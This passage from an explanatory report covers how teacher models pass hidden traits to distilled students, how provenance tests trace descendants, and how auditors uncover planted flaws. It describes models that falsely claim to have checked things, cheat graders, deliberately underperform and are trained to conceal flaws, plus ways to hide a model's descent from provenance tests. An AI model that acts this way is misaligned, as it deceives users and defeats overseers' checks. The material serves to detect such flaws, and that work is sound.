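Mixing in clean answers usually weakens what the tainted ones teach. In *Phantom Transfer*, the share of tainted answers determined the effect, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. For the backdoors planted by Souly and colleagues, the absolute number had mattered. One reader of the follow-up post suspects that clean answers actively counteract the planted sentiment as well as diluting it. Tang and Yen replaced part of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's answers to the same questions. With half of them replaced, Qwen2.5's harm avoidance rose from 31 to 47 per cent, about the level it reached when trained on the original teacher's answers alone. Granite's rose from 28 to 38 per cent, and three quarters of the answers had to be replaced before it reached the equivalent level.

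Diluting tainted data with clean data can also cause the teacher's disposition to pass on. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that always replied in German to write 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. A student with the same base model, trained only on these, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 sequences that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English. More training on the tainted sequences alone did not have this effect, so the clean data must have caused it.

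Their explanation is that the tainted examples always combine a task (continuing numbers) with a cue (the name). Nothing in them tells the student which of the two goes with German, and it puts the trait down to the task, which is the more prominent. Clean examples of the same task, without German, leave the cue as the only candidate. The researchers express this in a simple regression model. It predicts what fraction L of the teacher's trait the student shows in ordinary conversation when the cue is present:

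L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm))

Here n is the number of tainted examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the tainted ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the student's resistance to attributing the tainted behaviour to the task and to the cue, and c is much larger. With n = 5,000 and the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3 per cent without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to about 76 per cent if they are of the same kind (q = 1), but leaves it at 3 per cent if they are unrelated (q = 0). Because the constants are illustrative, the close match to the measured 72 per cent is not evidence for the formula, but the formula does reproduce the general pattern of the results.

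A harmful trait behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at simple tasks, each with an instruction that openly asked the model just to satisfy the grading program. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of general questions when that instruction was present. When four fifths of the training examples were honest answers under an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent with the grading instruction and stayed near 4 per cent with the ordinary one. Replacing the honest answers with general-purpose data gave rates between 6 and 10 per cent.

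The start-up would be at risk if something marked F's answers and no others, such as a fixed greeting from the medical company's software. If those answers were mixed with another model's answers to similar questions, the student might learn to make F's false claims about checking only when the greeting is present, and a test without the greeting would miss them. Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardising such marks before mixing, but they have not tested this. Dilution worked as hoped in the experiments where the tainted and clean answers followed the same prompts in the same format, as in *Imprinting*.

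### Training the student afterwards

The last resort is to let the student acquire the disposition and then train it out. Tang and Yen tried three ways of doing this, each with 5,000 examples, on students of the original and the harm-accepting Qwen teacher. After the first, supervised fine-tuning on answers from a public safety data set, harm avoidance fell below 8 per cent in all four students, accuracy on science questions dropped by 13 to 27 points, and the models complied with at least 60 per cent of harmful requests in one test. A data set labelled as safety material can evidently do harm, and a developer who didn't retest the model would have released a much worse one than they started with.

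The second method was preference training on pairs of answers from the same data set, with the safer answer marked as preferred. This raised harm avoidance in every student. For the harm-accepting teacher's students, harm avoidance rose from 31 to 39 per cent in Qwen2.5 and from 28 to 66 per cent in Granite, and compliance with harmful requests fell sharply. The third method used invented workplace dilemmas in the style of the test. It also raised harm avoidance, usually by less, but did not significantly change compliance with harmful requests.

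The table compares several countermeasures using Tang and Yen's figures. For each one, it gives the number of points by which the harm-accepting teacher's student still fell short of the original teacher's student after both had received the same treatment. The student trained on mixed data is instead compared with one trained only on the original teacher's answers.

| Countermeasure | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
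|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 17 |
| Rewording by Ministral | 13 | 10 |
| Rewording by Granite | 34 | 12 |
| Half the answers from the original teacher | −2 | 6 |
| General preference training afterwards | 13 | 7 |
| Preference training on workplace dilemmas | 15 | 8 |

Preference training left a difference in both students, and how much that matters depends on what the developer wants. Granite's developer might reasonably be satisfied, because Granite ended up at 66 per cent, far more careful than the untreated student of the original teacher at 45. Qwen2.5 stayed below that benchmark. The training also made Granite too cautious in some scenarios. When only property was at stake and going ahead was sensible, the harm-accepting teacher's student went ahead 75 per cent of the time, down from 93.

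### What a careful developer can do, and at what cost

Changing the source of the answers was the most effective step in these experiments, and it is easiest to do before training. The start-up can test F for refusals and, in situations that leave the choice open, for habits it would not want in S. The tests take a few hours of computation and some thought about which habits matter. Any model that will reword the answers is worth testing too.

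If F passes but doubts remain, the start-up can collect answers to the same questions from a second, unrelated teacher and use them for at least half of the data. This requires a second round of generation, and the second teacher may be worse at writing doctors' letters. The start-up should use the same prompts and format for both sets, and remove greetings or signatures that would show which teacher wrote an answer. Filtering by keyword or with a language model takes little effort and removes obvious problems, so it is worth doing, but passing the filter is not evidence that the student will be free of the teacher's disposition.

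A comparison student is the best safeguard against misreading figures like Granite's. The start-up trains it on the second teacher's answers alone and gives both students the same tests. Tang and Yen needed less than two hours on one high-end processor for each student, so a small firm can afford this. Because results vary between runs, it should train at least three students per teacher. Choosing a student from a different family than F prevents most subliminal transfer at no extra cost, though Granite's results show that other kinds of transfer remain.

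Preference training at the end needs a few thousand pairs of answers, and the start-up then has to retest everything the model was supposed to do well. The training works on the trait it targets, so the start-up has to know what that trait is. Questioning the finished student directly may help to identify it. In *Phantom Transfer*, a judge found something odd in every set of answers to direct questions when the student had a planted preference that did not depend on a cue. However, it also flagged a clean model in 30 per cent of cases, and it did much worse when the preference depended on a cue.

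The start-up can do all of this only if it knows which model wrote each answer. Recording this while collecting the data takes almost no effort, but reconstructing it a year later may be impossible.

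## Can the descendants of a flawed model be identified?

The laboratory that released B has no list of the people who built on it. Once it has found B's habit of falsely claiming to have checked things, it will want to identify F, M, S and any other model that might share the habit. It can start with the parent models that makers have declared on model-sharing sites. To fill the gaps, it can use a provenance test, which uses weights or outputs to judge whether one model descends from another. Such tests work fairly well on small collections of open models, but searching all published models is much harder.

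### What makers declare

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the parent tags and descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to draw family trees.

One tree starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members over five generations. Only 18 of the 146 descendants, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantised versions, are tagged with IBM's model as their parent. Only two of the fine-tunes have descendants of their own, and one has many more than the other. To find the other 128 descendants, IBM has to follow the tags from child to grandchild, and in some other trees the chain is nearly 40 generations long.

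If a model's parent tag is missing, neither that model nor its descendants can be traced back to the base model through tags. If four in five makers tagged the parent of their model, a model four steps below the base would have a complete chain of tags only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴).

The description on a model's page, its model card, could help where a tag is missing, but only 67 per cent of the models had a card. Most of the models without one also had no declared relatives, so models with unrecorded origins tend to have the least text from which to infer them. A child's card is also about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30 per cent of derivative models have cards with wording such as "automatically generated". Someone who reads only a grandchild's page may therefore never see a warning that the laboratory adds to B's card.

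Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parent and child models and found that they differed in 15 per cent of cases, usually with fewer restrictions on the child. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement. The researchers think developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Each change of licence removes a clue that a laboratory could use to trace where a model came from.

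Models in the same family resemble each other in these declared properties, which the paper calls traits. This is not evidence that they share dispositions, because the comparison covers only what makers wrote about their models.

### How much of the record is missing

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, examined more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face. About 36 per cent had no model card. The researchers used a language model to read the cards of the rest, and about a third of those contained nothing useful about the model's origin. Altogether, about 60 per cent of the models lacked this information.

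Even the useful cards often named only the original base and left out the models in between. After reading 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the useful ones named the actual parent, or at most about a fifth of all models. Some of the remaining models have no parent to name, so the share among true descendants is probably somewhat higher. A year later, a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues collected still had no card, so documentation had hardly improved.

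A card that names only B is enough for the laboratory if the flaw arose in B, but not if it arose in F. The laboratory then has to know which of B's many descendants came through F.

### Comparing weights

When a suspected descendant's weights are public, the laboratory can compare them with B's. Fine-tuning usually moves weights a short distance, while models trained from different random starts end up far apart. Horwitz and colleagues used this to develop a method called MoTHer, which calculates the straight-line distance between two models' weights in each layer and averages it over the layers. In a tree of 21 image models, this average had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models in the tree.

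Adapters leave even clearer evidence of descent. If the medical company made F with a LoRA adapter of width 16, then subtracting each table in B from the same table in F gives the product of two tables only 16 wide. If G has an adapter of the same width on the same base, each table in F differs from the same table in G by a product of two tables at most 32 wide. Tables from unrelated models almost never differ this simply.

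A distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first. To work that out, the researchers use kurtosis, which measures how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. The numbers −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1 have a kurtosis of 1, while −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 have the same average squared deviation but a kurtosis of 4. In the models they studied, kurtosis rose during general pretraining and fell during specialised fine-tuning, so if two models are linked by fine-tuning, the one with the higher value is probably the parent. The tester has to know which kind of training each model had. An algorithm then picks the tree with the smallest total distance, with a penalty for links that conflict with the order inferred from kurtosis.

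Horwitz and colleagues tested this on sets of 105 image classifiers, each set made up of five trees. They counted a link as correct only if both the parent and the direction were right. MoTHer found every link when the models used adapters of different widths, 94 per cent with full fine-tuning, and 83 per cent when the trees mixed the two. Quantising half of the models lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. MoTHer also reconstructed the history of five versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with one mistake. The classifiers had about 86 million weights each, so the results may not carry over fully to language models at least 80 times that size.

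The laboratory's task is simpler than rebuilding a whole tree, because it only needs to know whether a file is close to B. In the experiments, the step that sorted models by their original base made no mistakes, although the researchers told the program how many bases there were. This step also used only a single layer, which saves a lot of computation.

Someone could still hide a model's descent from this comparison by reordering B's units, as in the tiny networks P and Q. The published file would behave exactly like B but be about as far from it as an unrelated model. A tester who suspected this could try to match the units up again, which would take extra work.

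### Comparing the next word

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that requires only sending prompts and reading replies, so it can be used on a model whose weights are not available, such as one offered only through a website. The tester chooses random prompts that different models are likely to continue differently, sends them to every model and records only the next token. The tester then measures how often the suspected descendant and the base model give the same token. Because unrelated models also agree sometimes, the tester measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models that are certainly not its ancestors.

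Suppose the laboratory sends 1,000 prompts to the suspect, to B and to one control. The suspect agrees with B on 300 prompts and with the control on 200. If we knew that unrelated models agree on exactly 20 per cent of prompts, the standard error of a rate measured on 1,000 prompts would be

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0126

The gap of 0.10 would then be 7.9 standard errors. But the control's 20 per cent is also a measurement, with its own chance variation. For a difference between two measured rates that average 0.25, the standard error is

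√(0.25 × 0.75 × 2 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0194

The gap is therefore about 5.2 standard errors. If the suspect were no closer to B than to the control, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 10 million tests.

The tester repeats this with every control, using a stricter threshold because there are several comparisons. With ten controls, the strongest result must have a probability below 0.05 ÷ 10 of arising by chance, the next strongest below 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the base only if it agrees with the base significantly more than with every control.

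This calculation rules out luck in the choice of prompts, but two models can also resemble each other because their developers trained them on similar text. Some pretrained models in the study were very alike, and one pair gave the same next token on 64 per cent of random prompts. Using more prompts makes this problem worse, because even weak resemblances become statistically significant. On the more varied of the two collections of models, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of true descendants found from 56 to 77 per cent, but the share of positive verdicts that were correct fell from 95 to 92 per cent.

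The two collections together had more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. Across both, the program used 3,000 prompts to find 80 to 90 per cent of descendants, and 90 to 95 per cent of its positive verdicts were correct. In those tests it had to pick the parent from all the candidates. When the tester asked about one named base, as the laboratory would with B, nearly all positive verdicts were correct.

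The accuracy of the test depends heavily on the controls. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than 10 per cent of positive verdicts were correct on the varied collection, which included models for medicine and programming. To test F, the laboratory should include other medical models among the controls. Otherwise, F may seem unusually close to B only because the controls are unusually far from both. Nikolić and colleagues expect very heavy fine-tuning to weaken the signal, and they did not test the method against makers who alter a model's replies to escape detection.

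### Shared wrong answers

The way a model receives its prompts can also hide the resemblance. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) re-tested several methods on models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. It measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Next-token agreement had an AUC of 0.988 when every model received plain text, but 0.556 when each model received prompts in its publisher's recommended format, which for chat models is a conversation template. The re-test used the agreement rate alone, without the controls, so it may understate how well the full method works. Still, whoever runs a hosted model chooses the format, and an outside tester usually can't change it.

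The Stemma method takes its name from the study of manuscripts, where scholars work out which copy came from which by looking for shared variants. To test whether a suspect model descends from a base model, the tester first gives the base 3,000 multiple-choice questions, each with the options in four different orders. A question is useful if the base keeps choosing the same wrong answer by a clear margin and an unrelated model rarely chooses it. The tester then gives the suspect the 40 best questions, again in four orders, and counts how many of the 160 replies repeat the base's mistakes.

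In one example, the base model was the pretrained Qwen-2.5-7B. Its chat-trained version gave the same answer as the base model on 39 of 40 selected questions, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21, because models often agree on correct answers.

Building the question set requires the base model's probabilities, which the laboratory has for B, but the test needs only text from the suspect model. Zhang and colleagues tried it on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. At a threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 1 per cent of the unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8 per cent of the related ones. Changes an operator might make, such as asking the model to play a character or giving it retrieved documents, had little effect on detection. On a separate set of 1,260 pairs that included such changes, the detection rate was 93.5 per cent.

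Stemma assumes that the suspect model can handle multiple-choice questions, which weak models often can't. It also assumes that the model's operator doesn't know which questions the tester will use. Most candidate questions come from one public set, so an operator could train a model to answer that set differently. Zhang and colleagues advise against accusing anyone based on a Stemma score alone.

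### Which model came first

Agreement between outputs, like distance between weights, is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came from the other. If a flawed model F was made from a model B without the flaw, the laboratory has to tell F's children from B. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tell parent from child without weights, using the probabilities that a model gives to text the tester supplies. Many programs for running models return these probabilities, as do some commercial services.

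The idea is that fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and a child model inherits most of that increase. Suppose an insurer makes a new model, K, by fine-tuning F on insurance codes. The table gives invented average log-probabilities per token, where a higher (less negative) number means a better fit.

| Model | Doctors' letters | Insurance codes |
|---|---|---|
| B | −2.0 | −1.8 |
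| F | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| K | −1.25 | −1.0 |

From F to K, only the fit to insurance codes rises clearly, as expected between a parent and its child. From B to K, the fit to both kinds of text rises, which suggests that B is an ancestor further back. From K to F, the fit to insurance codes falls, so F can't be K's child. The researchers' main method, TRACE-Edge, uses these differences to score every possible link and chooses the tree with the highest total score.

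Ogawa and colleagues tested a method for identifying a model's parent on 25 small trees of related models, built from three base models and seven tasks. With the actual training examples, it identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a random guess in a tree of seven models. With new examples of the same kind, it still did better on average than comparing the models' outputs.

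The method requires the tester to know every task used for fine-tuning and to have every model in the tree, including the intermediate ones. It does not handle merges, and the models within each test tree all had the same training settings. The laboratory would not have the doctors' letters and often would not have the intermediate models.

### Searching nearly two million models

A test that works well on one suspect model can fail when used to search a large collection, because so many of the models searched are unrelated. If a test wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of unrelated models, a search of 1.86 million models produces about 186 false matches. The table assumes a base with 146 descendants, as Granite has, and a test that finds 128 of them, roughly the share that Stemma detects.

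| Unrelated models wrongly flagged | False matches | Share of flagged models that are true descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,600 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,860 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 186 | 41% |
| 0.001% | 19 | 87% |

The table is optimistic, because a stricter threshold normally misses more descendants. Current experiments are too limited to establish which row applies. Zhang and colleagues used 672 unrelated pairs. Even if a test flagged none of them, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.45 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean about 8,300 false matches across the site. The pairs also came from only 56 models, so they provide less information than 672 independent pairs would.

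Before running any test, the laboratory can leave out models that its competitors uploaded before B existed, image and speech models, and files whose tables of weights have the wrong shape, though it should allow for descendants that lost or gained layers. Where weights are public, it can compare one layer of each remaining file with B's. A false match from an output test would usually fail that comparison, because a model that happens to answer like B still has different weights. A second output test would help less, because similar training text could mislead both tests.

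Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Stemma takes about 38 seconds per suspect on one high-end processor, not counting the time to load the model. Checking all 1.86 million models would take a little over two years on one processor, or about eight days on a hundred.

### Merges and their several parents

MoTHer and TRACE-Edge build trees in which each model has only one parent, so they can't correctly place M, which has two. This hardly matters for the laboratory's main purpose. F and G both started from B, so M's weights are also close to B's, and comparing them directly should flag M.

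Identifying the fine-tunes that went into M takes more work, but it is possible if the candidates are available. Suppose F changes two of B's weights by +0.04 and +0.02, and G changes the same two by −0.02 and +0.04. If M differs from B by +0.01 and +0.03 at those weights, the only shares of F and G that fit both numbers are one half each. In a real model, the same few shares would have to fit billions of weights, so a plain merge of known parents should be easy to recognise. Further training after the merge, or an unpublished parent, would make the parents harder to identify.

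Horwitz and colleagues ran a small experiment on a harder kind of merge, in which they averaged pairs of unrelated image models and then fine-tuned the results. They identified both parents of every merged model, though one parent was sometimes much less similar to it than the other. In one case, the cosine similarity was 0.98 to one parent, 0.19 to the other, and about zero to the unrelated third model. Language-model merges usually combine related models, so the tester would have to subtract the common base first, as in the calculation with F and G.

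### Students that copied only the answers

Comparing weights can't connect S to F, because S contains none of F's weights. The tests on outputs also leave the connection uncertain. Stemma's benchmark includes several distilled models, but Zhang and colleagues group each one with the model whose weights it started from. A Mistral model that learned from a DeepSeek model's answers, for example, counts as a descendant of Mistral. The benchmark therefore measures how well Stemma finds copied weights and doesn't show whether it can find teachers.

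A student learns to write somewhat like its teacher, so S might agree with F more often than other models do. The laboratory would be most likely to notice this on medical questions, with other medical models as controls, because S learned from F's medical answers. But a positive result could mean that S contains weights copied from F, that S learned from F's answers, or that the two models learned from similar text. Nikolić and colleagues list similar training data among the likely causes of false positives. Where both models' weights are public, comparing them would rule out copying, but the other two explanations would remain.

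A simpler approach is to ask the model who made it, but the reply is weak evidence. One of DeepSeek's students did introduce itself by its teacher's name. But a model could also pick up the wrong company's name from web pages containing other models' answers, without deliberate distillation. The name can also come from a default system prompt, such as Qwen's, which a descendant may keep and an operator can rewrite.

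The absence of a teacher's name is also unreliable evidence about a model's descent. The open replication with Gemma 3 showed that a start-up can delete the teacher's name from its data and produce a student that has the teacher's habits but never names it.

The teacher's owner sometimes has better evidence than anyone who examines the student. Anthropic's allegations, for example, drew on account activity. The medical company could look for similar patterns if it offers F only through its own service. The laboratory that released B has no such account records, because people run B on their own machines.

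Developers can also train a hidden mark, or watermark, into a model before release so that they can recognise its descendants later. They cannot add one to copies of B that people have already downloaded. According to Nikolić and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning can weaken such marks, and adding them may make the model slightly worse.

### Models that outsiders cannot reach

If the medical company runs F only inside hospitals, no provenance test can find it, because F has no public page, no downloadable file and no address to which the laboratory could send a prompt. A narrow public product is only slightly easier to examine. An assistant that discusses only appointments would probably decline to answer 160 exam questions, even if it is built on B.

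The company itself may not know what it runs, for instance because a contractor built F. The laboratory could help by publishing B's 40 selected questions and its wrong answers, so that any operator could test its own systems in a few minutes, without the restrictions placed on public users. A maker who wanted to hide a model's origin could then train it to stop giving those answers, so the laboratory could keep a second set of questions secret for cases where it suspects such concealment.

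## Can a descendant be tested for the flaw and repaired?

Even if the medical company has run the laboratory's questions and learned that F comes from B, it still doesn't know whether F falsely claims to have checked things. Depending on what the doctors' letters said, fine-tuning may have weakened or strengthened the habit. A model unrelated to B could also have the habit, because another developer's reinforcement learning may have rewarded it too. The laboratory can use descent to decide which models to test first, but someone still has to test each one.

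### What a test of behaviour can miss

The company can repeat the test that exposed the habit in B, giving F the same requests and counting its false claims. It should use F's own system prompt and include the kinds of requests F receives in hospitals, because a trait can depend on the prompt, as the preference for wolves did in Nief and colleagues' experiments.

A clean result only limits how common the flaw can be. If F gives n answers without a false claim, its true rate could still be about 3/n, because a model with that rate would produce n clean answers about 5 per cent of the time. After 1,000 clean answers, the rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. A hospital group that sends F 100,000 requests a month could then receive about 300 false claims each month.

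This calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones. Collecting more answers won't reveal a flaw that appears only in a setting the test leaves out. AuditBench, a collection of 56 fine-tuned models with planted flaws, includes one that gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else, so a tester who never claimed to work there would miss the flaw. AuditBench also trained its models not to admit their flaws, so asking them directly rarely helps.

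### Making the model describe itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with several hundred fine-tunes of one base model, each with a known planted behaviour, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They trained a single LoRA adapter that, when attached to any of these models, makes it describe its own behaviour. A tester can then attach the adapter to an unfamiliar fine-tune of the same base and ask that model what is unusual about its behaviour.

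On AuditBench, an AI agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its flaw. At least one guess was right 59 per cent of the time when the agent had the adapter, compared with 53 per cent with the next best tool. The adapter also had some success with flaws unlike any it had trained on. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. For these models, the adapter's reports led to a correct description of the harmful behaviour in 58 per cent of attempts.

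The method is weaker for inherited flaws. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains an adapter to answer questions about the change that a fine-tune's task vector, τ, makes. If F inherited its false claims from B, τ does not contain them. Shenoy and colleagues tested this case by training adapters on base models that already had a planted flaw. The models then described the flaw in 8 and 10 per cent of answers, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when the flaw was planted after the adapter was trained. Without an adapter, they never described it.

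A rate of 8 per cent could be enough to prompt a closer look, but only if false reports are rarer. In another test, the adapter produced reports of deliberate underperformance in 33 per cent of answers from models trained to underperform deliberately, and in 16 per cent of answers from comparable models without that habit.

### Comparing a child's activations with its parent's

A tester with the weights of both parent and child can look directly for the effect of fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran parent and child models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. They recorded the residual stream halfway through each network for the first five tokens and averaged the difference between child and parent.

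The researchers interpreted this difference in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that leads the model to name a related word, and they added it to the child's activations while the child answered everyday requests. With the difference added, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

An agent based on GPT-5 then used this material to guess what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With five questions to the models, it identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of them. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The details were harder to identify. The first agent got most of them right for 30 per cent of the models and the second for 1 per cent.

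All 33 models had trained on narrow data. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting, because a model whose training examples all share one concept can reduce its loss by representing that concept all the time. Adding one web passage for every ten training examples weakened the trace considerably, and when there were as many passages as examples, the agents could no longer reliably name even the subject of the training data. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The method would therefore quickly show that F had trained on doctors' letters, but it might show nothing about a habit F picked up from a large and varied data set.

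Subtracting the parent's activations also removes anything the two models share. If B and F make false claims equally often and in the same way, the difference won't show the habit.

### Reading a trait from an adapter or from data

If a student acquired a trait subliminally, its adapter may be enough to identify it. Amjith and colleagues call their method the weight lens. For each candidate word w, they find the direction d in the original model's activations that distinguishes that word from the others. They then measure how much the adapter's changes, ΔW, add along that direction, summed over the tables of weights that write to the residual stream:

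score(w) = sum of |d · ΔW|²

Suppose one table's update has the rows (0.3, 0.1) and (0, 0.1). The direction for "owl" selects the first row, and the direction for "lamp" selects the second. The score for "owl" is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10 and the score for "lamp" is 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, so "owl" is the better guess.

The researchers ranked 12,688 English words this way for 30 students that had trained only on number sequences. The teacher's favourite animal or colour came first for 24 of them and among the first ten for all 30. The misses included "kitten" ranked ahead of "cat" and "turquoise" ahead of "teal". The method needs the adapter and the original model, but not the training data or any answers from the student. When the researchers instead ranked 30 possible answers by how probable the student made them, the trait came first for at most 17 students, compared with 25 for the weight lens.

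The test always ranks some word first, even for a student without any trait, so the tester has to compare the top score with those of harmless students trained in the same way. With ten such students for reference, the scores separated students with and without a trait almost perfectly. However, the traits were simple concepts that the teachers got from system prompts. A habit such as claiming to have checked a source has no single word that would rank first.

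The data from which a student learned can also give away its teacher's trait, even if no reader would notice it there. The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* keeps the original model's weights fixed and searches for the system prompt that makes the teacher's answers most probable. If a system prompt gave the teacher its trait, the average loss under any candidate prompt s is

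loss(s) = loss(true prompt) + D(s)

D measures how far the model's predictions under s differ from its predictions under the true prompt. It is never negative, and under mild conditions it is zero only for the true prompt, so a perfect search with enough data would find that prompt.

The search used in practice is approximate. It first finds 128 lists of numbers that work like a system prompt but aren't words. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt and builds the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the recovered prompt included the teacher's favourite animal. The average loss was 0.523 with no system prompt, 0.437 with the recovered one and 0.410 with the true one, so the recovered prompt gave about three quarters of the true prompt's improvement. Seven other search methods never recovered the animal.

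The method even worked on data from which students had learned almost nothing, such as number sequences written by Llama models, so a developer could use it to check data before training a student. It was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt naming the animal but then selected a different one. F's habits are in its weights, so they are more like the steering-vector case. Recovered prompts can also include invented details. One correctly described a flattering assistant but also mentioned being judgmental about carbohydrates.

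### Teaching a student to confess for its teacher

Distillation can also help developers find or avoid a hidden flaw. Researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed distilling a suspect model into a weaker one that its developers trust. If the student picks up the flaw, it may be worse than the teacher at hiding it. If it doesn't, the developers have made the trusted model more capable without passing on the flaw. The plan fails if the student learns both the flaw and how to hide it.

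Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tested the first half of this idea on fourteen AuditBench models, all fine-tuned from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They had each suspect answer ordinary chat requests, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers and on the suspect's probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. They asked this student 50 questions, such as what makes it different from other assistants, and counted how often it admitted the flaw. The table gives the average admission rates in per cent, using each student's highest rate at any point in training.

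| System prompt during questioning | Suspect | Student |
|---|---|---|
| The model's usual fictional identity | 4 | 16 |
| Encouragement to be honest | 7 | 40 |
| A direct request to disclose | 22 | 65 |

Taking the highest rate out of many could exaggerate the effect, so the researchers also ran the procedure with a teacher that had no planted flaw. For twelve of the fourteen flaws, its student appeared to admit the flaw in at most 1.5 per cent of answers to the direct request. For the other two, the figure was 16.5 per cent, because a model pressed to name a hidden goal often makes one up. Students of the models that had those two flaws admitted them in 97 and 100 per cent of answers.

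The flaws mostly passed to students even when no training example visibly showed them. One teacher model became more cheerful as a conversation went on, which single answers can't show, yet its student described the habit in over 80 per cent of answers. Removing every answer that displayed a flaw from the training data did not significantly change how often students reported having the flaw.

For a few flaws, the student's confessions rose sharply and then fell as training continued. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that the student learns the flaw faster than it learns to hide it. The fall largely disappeared when the suspect models had never learned to conceal their flaws, which supports this explanation. Testing only the finished student could therefore miss the confession, so it makes sense to question the student repeatedly during training.

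The method worked poorly under two other conditions. Students that started from a Llama model with 8 billion weights confessed in only 18 per cent of answers, less often than the suspects themselves. When the suspects had learned concealment by a different training method, their students confessed in only 7 per cent of answers on average. The researchers lean towards the explanation that these suspects could no longer describe their flaws, though they may instead have hidden them better. The researchers had already left out models that learned a flaw by imitating examples of it, because such models rarely describe the flaw even before they are trained to hide it. B may likewise be unable to report that it makes false claims.

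### Why an inherited flaw is the hardest to see from inside

The table compares what each method needs and whether it could find a flaw that F took unchanged from B.

| Method | What the tester needs | Could it find an unchanged flaw from B? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | The ability to send prompts to F | Yes, in the situations the test covers |
| Introspection adapter | F's weights and hundreds of labelled fine-tunes of B | Sometimes |
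| Activation differences | The weights of F and B | No, because the flaw cancels out |
| Weight lens | F's adapter and the weights of B | No, because the adapter contains only F's own changes |
| Recovering a prompt from data | F's answers and the weights of B | No, because B already predicts that part of the answers |
| Distilling F into a student | F's answers, preferably with probabilities | Only if the student starts without the flaw |

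The laboratory could try using the corrected model B2 as the reference instead of B. The difference between F and B2 includes both F's fine-tuning and whatever the correction changed, so the habit would no longer cancel out, though it might still be hard to see. When Minder and colleagues compared narrowly fine-tuned chat models with their pretrained-only ancestors, the narrow subject dominated the difference, even though the difference also included all the chat training. F's fine-tuning on doctors' letters could hide a missing correction in the same way.

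B2 is more promising as a student for F because it lacks the habit but is closely related to F. Prasanna and colleagues got almost the same confession rate (63 per cent instead of 65) when the student shared the suspect's pretrained ancestor but had different chat training. They did not test a flaw that the suspect had inherited. The laboratory can check for the habit simply by testing F's behaviour. The inside methods are most useful for flaws that F acquired on its own and that nobody thought to test for.

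### Retraining and rebuilding

If F makes false claims, the company can train it further on examples of honest answers. Relatively few relevant examples weakened planted backdoors, but preference training left part of a teacher's disposition in distilled students. The company has to choose examples that cover the situations where F makes false claims, then check that F still writes good letters.

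The company can address the cause by rebuilding F from B2 with the original letters, if it still has them and can afford the training. The rebuilt F needs the same test as the old one, because letters that strengthened the habit in B could partly restore it in B2.

The start-up has to retrain S or build it again. If it must reuse F's answers, it can try inoculation prompting. The student trains with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait and later runs without that prompt, so that it associates the trait with the prompt. Prasanna and colleagues tried this while teaching a student mathematics from a teacher model with a favourite animal. The student picked up less of the preference when the prompt named the animal precisely, and its mathematics did not suffer. A vague prompt helped little, so the technique suits a known flaw better than an unknown one.

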